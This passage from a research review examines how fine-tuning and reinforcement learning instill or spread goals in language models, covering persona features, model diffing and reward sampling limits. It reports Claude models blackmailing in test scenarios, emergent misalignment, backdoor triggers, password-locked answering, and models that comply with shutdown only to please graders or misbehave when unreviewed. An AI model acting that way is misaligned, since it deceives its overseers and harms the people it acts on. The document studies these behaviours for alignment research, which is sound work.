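| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar weakness. After training on test-like scenarios, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

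In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left that step out, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, almost as high as with no additional training. Both versions used the same dilemmas, so the dataset's difference from the tests can't alone explain the improvement. The improvement depended on what the answers conveyed about the reasons for acting well.

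Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had it act on its own with software tools. They suggest that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. In one test it misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

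Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

### What would reconcile the two

Narrow training can spread good character as well as bad. Askin and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on good answers for almost any one subject and task brought its misalignment close to zero on a broad set of questions. The difference between good and bad character must therefore lie in something other than whether they can spread.

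Some of the difference comes from what people count as success. A model that gives misaligned answers to 40 percent of general questions is alarming, but developers would call training for good behavior a failure if it worked on only 40 percent of them. The two kinds of study also differ in how closely the tests resemble the training. Tests for emergent misalignment mostly use chat questions, as the training did, whereas Claude's safety training had to carry over from chats to independent work with tools. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment also spreads less when the task changes.

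The rest of the difference may come from how surprising the examples are. A chat model assigns a very low probability to bad medical advice, so fitting the advice requires a large change, and a change of character is an efficient way to make it. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted temptation in 78 percent of the tests, so ordinary examples of resisting required little change, and nothing in them favored a change of character over a small local adjustment. Careful ethical reasoning was less typical of the model, so examples of it would have required a larger change.

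Three findings fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues found that training a model on a new text affected its responses in other contexts more when the text's keyword had been improbable. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reduced the spread of bad behavior by training with a prompt that made the behavior expected. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on highly aligned answers reduced harmful actions further when the answers followed an instruction to stop at nothing, which made them less expected.

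Surprise alone can't be enough to change a model's character, because random strings are extremely surprising and learning them doesn't have that effect. The training examples also have to suggest something the model already represents and can apply in many contexts. Bad advice suggests a malicious person and good advice with reasons suggests a principled one, but an unexplained refusal to blackmail someone fits many characters.

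An experiment could test this explanation by training one model on good and bad examples to which it initially assigns equally low probability, some with reasons and some without, and measuring how far each behavior spreads across the same range of subjects and tasks. If the explanation is right, good and bad behavior should spread about equally far when the examples are equally improbable and point equally clearly to a character. A goal that matches no character or concept should spread less and would need examples from more of the situations where it should apply.

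## What reinforcement learning can reach

Most of the experiments so far trained models on example answers. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can strengthen only behaviors that appear in the model's own sampled answers. So for some goals, the training method may matter more than how unnatural the goal is.

### The wait for a first reward

If a model shows the desired behavior with probability p each time it answers, it needs 1/p answers on average to get its first reward. That is 100 answers if p is 0.01 and a billion if p is one in a billion. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, sampled 768 answers for each training step. At that rate, the model would get about eight rewards per step if p is 0.01, but would need about 1.3 million steps on average to get one if p is one in a billion.

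The two behaviors are much closer when measured in bits, at 6.6 and 30. An adapter that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold the second in 15 parameters. But each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts before the first reward. The training needed to instill an improbable behavior should therefore grow roughly in proportion to its bits in supervised fine-tuning, and exponentially in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward.

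Reinforcement learning usually can't teach a model to produce an arbitrary string, because the number of answers needed to guess it grows exponentially with its length. Guessing three tokens would take about 10^15 answers. When the string is a trigger, though, the trainer can put it in the prompt. To learn triggered caution, the model then only has to choose the safer option now and then, which it already does. So an arbitrary condition on the input need not stop rewards from instilling a goal.

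Getting a first reward is not always enough. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact line of film dialogue about a box of chocolates. In some runs, they first trained the models on supervised examples to make the line more likely.

| Model | Probability of the line before rewards | After rewards |
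|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after supervised examples | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after supervised examples | 42.8% | 100% |

A model rewarded for 0.31 percent of its answers needs only about 320 answers to earn its first reward, yet training barely helped Qwen2-1.5B. Such rare rewards apparently had little effect in runs of this length, possibly because the training also penalized departures from the original model.

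### Secrets among the training records

Tan and colleagues planted the random identifiers in training data as part of a larger comparison of the two methods. The main task was to read a field, such as an employee's ID, from a personnel record in the prompt. The researchers mixed in questions whose answers were not in the prompt: 18 random two-digit codes and 36 random eight-digit identifiers. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on a small Qwen model with each method, for three passes over the data. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common method.

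Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached 100 percent on the ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning also stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of those in the eight-digit identifiers, while GRPO stored none. Supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits when the identifier appeared once in the training set, and 18.9 when it appeared four times.

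The two-digit codes are more informative because the model could sometimes guess them. Before training, encoding a code took an average of 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550. The model sampled 1,536 answers for each code that appeared 64 times, so we would expect about three correct guesses per code. The actual number ranged from 0 to 10. Training lowered the average only to 8.9 bits, still worse than the 6.6 bits that uniform guessing among all two-digit codes would give. The code that the model guessed ten times improved by 0.48 bits, while codes it never guessed improved by 0.10. Rewards strengthened the right answers, but far too slowly for the model to memorize them in three passes.

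GRPO can store details of answers that the model already gives often. On three-digit addition, it stored about 57 bits specific to its 2,000 training problems, while supervised fine-tuning stored about 193. A reward carries at most about one bit, but it reinforces the whole answer that earned it. These results come from one small model with standard settings. Longer training might have stored the two-digit codes, since each gain makes the next correct guess more likely.

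### New abilities or reweighted ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever gives a language model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that current methods only reweight answers the model could already give. They let models make k attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but the original models overtook them on math, programming and visual problems when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions stayed well ahead of its original version.

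*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B. The model's accuracy with one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

A model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, while training too long on easier problems made others unsolvable. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a different objective solved three problems that neither the original model nor a GRPO-trained one solved.

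The type of task also matters. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did not expand the range of pure reasoning problems a model could solve. But when the model had to search for documents and each search depended on the last, reinforcement learning led to a net gain of four solvable problems, while training on expert solutions led to a loss of four. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent learned to solve problems that the original model had failed in 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time.

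Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense all training only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give. For instilling goals, what matters is whether training can turn a behavior the model almost never produces into one it usually produces. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests that it can if the training problems are slightly too hard for the model. Pretraining in that study covered problems with up to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those and on even longer ones, but no reinforcement learning raised it on the problems that pretraining had covered. We would expect this from the sampling limit, since the model occasionally solves problems that are slightly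 too hard, which earns it some reward, and it can still improve on them.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If rewards mostly strengthen what a model already does, they might help even when they don't depend on getting the answer right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that such rewards sometimes help. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

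The Qwen model often reasoned by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28 percent when they didn't. Training on useless rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why random rewards would strengthen one habit over another. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how much one update can multiply a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2, a token with a probability of 50 percent can gain ten percentage points in one update, while a token at 1 percent can gain only 0.2. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the resulting bias toward likely tokens is too weak to explain the gains, and they also found gains in Llama models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to an accurate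 model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. Some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to a prompt format that had lowered its starting score.

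Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too. They took two versions of an OLMo model from successive training stages and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 and 2.9 with another. The later version's best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent, but most runs gained far less. In another test, they replaced the math questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, and the best run still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent.

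Random rewards can also make a model worse. When Clay and colleagues used them to train an OLMo model on 100 math prompts, its score on school math problems fell from 86 to about 32 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question. But these rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any ability they bring out must come from the model and its prompts. A developer who sees a behavior become more common during reinforcement learning therefore can't assume that the reward favored it.

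Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that initial probability is an incomplete measure of naturalness. Two copies of OLMo each solved 3.5 percent of the problems before training. When trained with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent. Initial probability determines how soon a model starts earning rewards, but models that start with the same probability can differ greatly in how much they learn from those rewards.

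### Reaching a behavior step by step

A developer can often avoid the long wait by rewarding partial success. Suppose a behavior has three steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1 in 1,000, so it gets all three right one time in a billion. If the developer rewards the first step until it is reliable, then the second, then the third, the model needs about 1,000 answers to earn its first reward for each step. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that the number of scored answers needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer when only the final result is rewarded, but grows linearly when each step is rewarded.

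Sun, Cao and colleagues tested this on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The model had to write programs, in a syntax the researchers had invented, for an imaginary factory that sorts robots by colored tape. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. That is 12,800 failures across 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then trained the model with the partial reward first and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. The model generated about 346,000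 answers during those 450 steps, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced about 35 rewards before the jump. If the run had been stopped after 300 steps, the task could have seemed impossible for the model to learn.

Partial credit has to lead the model toward the solution, which may require the trainer to know the solution. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct partial credit for five steps toward solving one competition problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the final answer counted. The model could already solve the problem occasionally before this training, though they present the result as learning a behavior with almost no initial support. They also tried a version first trained not to give the right answer. With partial credit, it learned some of the steps but never solved the problem.

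Supervised examples can also give reinforcement learning a starting point. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on tasks that combined several simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but never sampled a complete solution, and rewards did not help them. After a modest number of supervised examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning produced large gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), examples of two-part problems were enough for rewards to extend the skill to problems with three to five parts. Rewards brought no improvement without those examples.

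### Which goals rewards can instill

Reward alone should be able to instill both general caution and triggered caution, because the model already makes cautious choices and the trainer controls the prompt. It may also be able to instill a goal that no human text describes, if a program can score it. In the chemical plant, a trainer could reward each answer by how much the chosen valve settings raised the sum of ten sensor readings. The model could start learning from its first few answers without a description of that quantity, as long as it varied the settings enough for some to score better than others.

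Demonstrations are necessary when the behavior is very improbable and only complete success earns a reward. Examples include reciting a random identifier or carrying out a long procedure that is useless until the last step. Even then, the demonstrations only have to make the behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to do the rest. Raising its probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred would be enough in principle, and backdoor experiments suggest that a few hundred examples can often raise it much further.

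But a reward depends only on what the model does, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior. Similarly, in math, a reward for the final answer reinforces a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to hard competition problems, they found at least one sound solution for only four of the six problems that a trained model had solved.

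Reinforcement learning favors motives the model already has. Suppose a developer rewards a model for accepting shutdown calmly. In one answer in 100, the model does so to please whoever grades it, and in one in 100,000, it does so because it is comfortable with being shut down. Both kinds of answer earn the same reward, so training reinforces the wish to please 1,000 times as often. The model may end up accepting shutdown every time without acquiring the goal the developer wanted. To favor the rarer motive, the developer would need situations in which the two motives lead to different behavior, such as ones where the model has reason to think nobody is grading it.

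## Whether fine-tuning builds new features or reuses old ones

Goals that earn the same reward may still be represented differently inside the model. If fine-tuning instills a goal by strengthening a concept the pretrained model already represents, the direction behind the new behavior should exist before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning has to build a new concept, the fine-tuned model should contain a direction with no counterpart in the original. *Model diffing* looks for such changes by comparing a model's internals before and after training.

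### Splitting activations into features

A layer's activations are hard to compare directly, because a model represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions, and the concepts overlap. Researchers separate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a frozen model. It learns a long dictionary of features, each of which is a direction. For every token, it works in two steps:

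1. An encoder gives each feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them.
2. A decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the dictionary until a sum of only a few features at a time closely matches the original activations. The activations on "oven" in a recipe might be 5 parts "baking", 2 parts "heat" and 1 part "instructions". Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and test what it does by steering the model with its direction.

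A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary note, does this for two models at once. Both models read the same text. Each feature j has a single strength f_j for each token but two directions, one per model. Leaving out a constant term,

original model's activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(original)
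fine-tuned model's activations ≈ Σ f_j × d_j(fine-tuned)

The lengths of a feature's two directions show which model uses it. A common score is

½ × (1 + (fine-tuned length − original length) / the larger of the two)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5. A feature whose vector in the original model has shrunk to zero length scores 1, so fine-tuning appears to have added it.

### Features that only looked new

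Early crosscoders found many features that scored close to 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these were probably not new. They compared the pretrained model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and traced the problem to the training term that keeps few features active. For each feature, this term charges

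f_j × (original length + fine-tuned length)

The penalty can make the crosscoder mislabel a shared feature in two ways. First, if the original model uses a feature only weakly, the crosscoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's direction in that model to zero, though this makes the match slightly worse. Second, it can split a feature in two. Suppose both models represent refusal with a direction of length 1. One shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, add f × (0 + 1) + f × (1 + 0), which is also 2f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

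To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that scored above 0.9 and measured how much of each was present in the original model's activations. Most failed. They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize length. Under this rule, splitting a feature in two takes up an extra place among the features kept. This crosscoder put fewer features above 0.9, but most of them passed.

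The features that passed were easy to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false, and several responded to different kinds of harmful request. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 percent of the features were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a user's message or the model's reply begins.

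Minder and colleagues also added features to the original model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They split the top-scoring features into two halves by how specific they were to the chat model. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the more specific half closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6 percent. Over whole replies, what the crosscoder failed to capture mattered at least as much as everything it captured, so it could have missed other new features.

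Even a feature that passes may not be new. Because each feature has a single activation strength shared by both models, the crosscoder can't represent a direction that both models have but use on different text. If chat training makes an old direction active on new text, the original model's activations lack it there, so it looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell this apart from a concept learned in chat training. People often correct each other's false statements in online arguments, so the false-statement feature could well be an old one that chat training made active on new text.

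### Searching for exclusive features

Other crosscoders have the opposite bias, toward shared features, because a shared feature helps reconstruct two models and an exclusive one helps with only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also found that exclusive features tend to activate often and on unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that apparent differences between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

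Two methods published in 2026 reserve room for exclusive features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) set aside 80 percent of the dictionary for them and added a training term that makes these features alone predict the difference between the two models' activations. They also ran both models on replies generated by each model, to bring out the effects of fine-tuning.

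Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with implanted false facts, some with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. In all ten, it found at least one feature that produced or suppressed the trained behavior when they steered with it. An earlier method succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on about half or fewer. No feature stood out when they compared two identical copies of a model, so the method doesn't seem to find differences where there are none.

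Most of these features also had their effect when added to the original models. One original model normally denied that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the researchers added the feature from the fine-tuned version with that false belief. Adding features from the misaligned models made the corresponding original models misaligned. The feature from the cat-loving model mostly made the original model talk about animals in general rather than cats.

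The misalignment result shows that the original model's later layers can act on the direction. Kassem and colleagues take it as evidence of a capability that was present but inactive. But the original model might never produce that direction itself, and a combination of old concepts, such as cakes, ovens and high heat, would have the same effect. Steering succeeded, but nobody checked read-out, the other test for having a concept.

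The second method is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). It divides the dictionary in advance into features for one model, features for the other and shared features. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, it usually recovered more of the exclusive ones than other crosscoders did, but it also labeled more shared concepts as exclusive.

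Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers and found a feature in Qwen3-8B that controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature had almost no effect in the other model. Most of the features that their method classed as exclusive to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. They also stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents something, since Llama surely has information about the Party's positions. Their method had trouble in early comparisons of a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison relevant to whether fine-tuning builds new features.

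The number of new features found with a crosscoder depends heavily on the crosscoder's design. Causal experiments are more informative because they test whether a particular direction causes a behavior.

### Readable traces of narrow training

A much simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, most of them unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference across texts at each of the first five tokens.

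They interpreted the average by inserting it into a prompt that leads a model to name what the inserted activations represent, and by steering the fine-tuned model with it. For the cat-loving model, the prompt produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats. Across the different kinds of model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training.

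An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent, using 50 questions.

These traces seem to be mostly overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by treating all text as if it were about baking. To test this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues took models with implanted false facts and found the average difference between their activations and the original model's. They then reset the activations along that direction to the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect if the difference was a bias that applied to all text. Results for the third were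 unclear because its activations had changed more generally.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. When the mix contained as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing also substantially weakened the implanted facts in one small Llama model, but the other models kept more of the facts after losing most of the trace. So the trace is largely separate from the new content.

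These traces are a crude case of reuse, since training has strengthened an existing topic in every context. The method is better suited to finding reuse than new concepts, because it uses words the model already has to describe what training changed. If a model had learned a quantity that no text describes, the method might produce only a list of unrelated words. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so results from narrowly trained models may not apply to broader training.

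### Features for characters

The best causal evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o as it processed part of its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and measured which features became more active on 44 test questions. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activation increased most and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

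The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although models trained on such mixtures showed no misalignment in the tests. Several of the other features represented sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

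Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues note that a reward carries little information and suggest that misalignment must therefore be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature for harmful characters made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Steering with 50 other features per model, chosen at random from the 200 that increased most, almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. But only about a fifth of the features they selected for their meaning worked, and how much a feature increased didn't predict its effect. Most of the largest changes involved things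 like conversation structure, so a feature that changes a lot during fine-tuning isn't necessarily what drives the new behavior.

These experiments show that old features are enough to produce the behavior, but not that fine-tuning builds nothing new. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from pretraining text, so it would lack any feature that fine-tuning created, and the only sign of such a feature would be a worse match to the activations. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, because they already knew which behavior to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

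### Removing a persona before it is needed

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identifies the persona in a model that had not yet been trained to misbehave. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a reply and then read it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The reply was the same both times, so any difference in the activations came from how the prompt described the speaker.

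For each of four subjects, including medicine and code, Nadaf summarized the differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the layer's 5,120 dimensions. The four persona subspaces overlapped by 51 percent on average, while two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.08 percent (4/5,120). The model therefore represented a reckless speaker similarly across the four subjects.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step, so that training could not use it. In separate runs, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model as it answered questions.

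| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with a random subspace of equal size removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strengths | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added at the same strengths | 0% |

This is strong evidence of reuse in this model, because a subspace that existed before the harmful training could produce the behavior by itself, and the behavior did not appear when training couldn't use that subspace. Removing the subspace only after training, while the model answered, eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment. The behavior may no longer have depended only on that subspace by then, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

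Nadaf also let the subspace stay active but stopped training from changing certain weights along its directions. The model became just as misaligned, at 26.6 percent compared with 26.7. Perhaps training reuses the persona by changing other weights that activate it, without changing the persona itself. But these runs trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the runs in the table, so the comparison is not exact.

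The removal also eliminated the narrow behavior. Before the intervention, 90 percent of the model's answers on the training subject contained the bad advice it had been trained to give, and afterward none did. This may be the most interesting result for the resource claim, because it resembles an experiment in which a model has to learn a behavior without the relevant concept. With the same data and training, the model learned neither the broad behavior nor the narrow one.

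That reading is premature for several reasons. Nadaf measured both behaviors on the same alignment scale, so anything that improved the model's answers in general would have reduced both. The removal may also have damaged the model's ability to represent any bad character, or characters in general, and Nadaf did not test for this. The random subspace had as many directions as the persona subspace, but the model may have used it much less. Removing directions is also more restrictive than lacking a concept, because the model can't rebuild anything along them. In two earlier attempts that Nadaf cites, training was only penalized for using such directions, and it got around the penalty both times.

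All of this comes from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through chat training, so the persona could have formed during either pretraining or chat training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found evidence for an early origin in a different model, OLMo-3-7B. They extracted directions for traits such as evil and flattery from successive stages of its pretraining. Some already worked after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and directions from early stages could still steer the finished chat model. But the early directions were only loosely aligned with the later ones, and humor had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

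### The first gradient step

If fine-tuning reuses a structure that already exists, its effect might be visible before any training has happened. Nadaf tested this with the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change some quantity. The measure has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training data. The first update of the common training algorithm Adam moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Call this list of +1s and −1s u.
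2. On questions unrelated to the training data, compute the margin M, which is the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Then compute its gradient, ∇M.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results: R = ∇M · u.

A positive R means the first update makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. For example, if a model with three parameters has u = (+1, −1, +1) and ∇M = (0.2, −0.1, −0.05), then R = 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the first step would raise the margin by about 0.25 times the step size.

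Nadaf compared code with security flaws with the same code presented as teaching material. R was higher for the first version in 69 percent of the 75 groups of test questions, but the average difference was only about 7 percent of R's size. R also predicted which questions' margins would move most over the next 375 updates, with a correlation of nearly 0.8.

But R mostly reflects something other than harmful intent. On a version of the measure that ignores gradient size, ordinary harmless chat pushed toward misalignment slightly more than the insecure code did, and scrambled insecure code pushed even more. After training, the models trained on the code as teaching material gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others. Much of the correlation seems to arise because some questions' margins move easily under any training.

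So the first update contains a small signal about intent, but it poorly predicts how a model will end up behaving. It would be especially unreliable for an unfamiliar goal, because if a model first has to build a concept, the first update may do very little toward the goal even if later updates succeed.

### What a test on a missing concept would look for

Nearly all these experiments trained models on things they could already represent, such as reckless advisers, cats and cake recipes. In those cases, we would expect fine-tuning to reuse existing concepts, whether or not it can also build new ones.

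Training a language model to process images comes closer to adding new features. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared features before and after such training in three models. They counted a feature as adapted if it responded to images and its direction was among the 25 percent that had turned most. Between 5 and 20 percent of features qualified, though the cutoff capped the share at 25 percent. They also started the new feature dictionary from the old one, so a completely new feature would probably have looked like an old one that had turned a long way. Many of the adapted features represented relations such as "above" and "left of", which are common in text, so much of what they found could be old concepts that images can now activate.

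A better test would use a target that the original model can be shown not to represent, such as the number of sensor pairs in which both readings are above normal or both are below. No single direction is likely to track this number before training, and a program can still reward the model for raising it. The sum of ten sensor readings would be a worse target, because if the model represents each reading along its own direction, some combination of those directions already tracks the sum, and a probe could find it before training. The researchers would also train a second copy of the model toward a familiar goal, such as keeping the plant's temperature low, with the same method and amount of data.

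To tell whether fine-tuning builds new features, researchers would first need to know that their tools can detect them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features as they emerge during pretraining, which offers a way to check. Comparing two identical models, as Kassem and colleagues did, would show how often the tools falsely detect a new feature.

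A direction in the fine-tuned model that tracks the number of matching pairs on new readings would be evidence of a new concept, provided no direction in the original model does the same. Removing this direction should stop the model from pursuing the goal, while removing an equally active random direction should not. Adding it to the original model would then show how much else training had to teach. If the original model starts adjusting the valves sensibly, training mainly had to build a detector and could reuse the rest. If nothing happens, training also had to connect the quantity to action.

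The model might also raise the reward without learning the quantity, for example by keeping every reading high. The researchers could catch this by testing the model on plants where high readings and matching pairs don't go together. Finding a new feature wouldn't show how much more data or how much larger an adapter it takes to build one than to reuse one, so they would also have to repeat the training while varying both.

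## Whether evidence about arbitrary conditions extends to alien objectives

Backdoor experiments show that a pretrained model can learn, with little training, to do something ordinary under an odd condition. This doesn't show that odd goals in general take little training, because a goal has both an objective and a condition under which the model pursues it, and either can be strange while the other is ordinary. The table sorts the main experiments by objective and condition.

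| | Familiar objective | Alien objective |
|---|---|---|
| Natural condition, or none | Solving math problems; general caution; bad advice about medicine; misbehaving when nobody will review the answers | Giving answers that another model finds more probable; defending the dignity of inanimate objects, if an odd combination counts as alien |
| Arbitrary condition | Switching to German after a trigger; answering well only with a password; triggered caution | No clear example |

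Almost all the evidence concerns familiar objectives. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to an alien one with their invented word for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability, but the model may have learned mainly to give short answers. Random strings and rearranged English don't belong in the table because a model that learns them is only predicting text.

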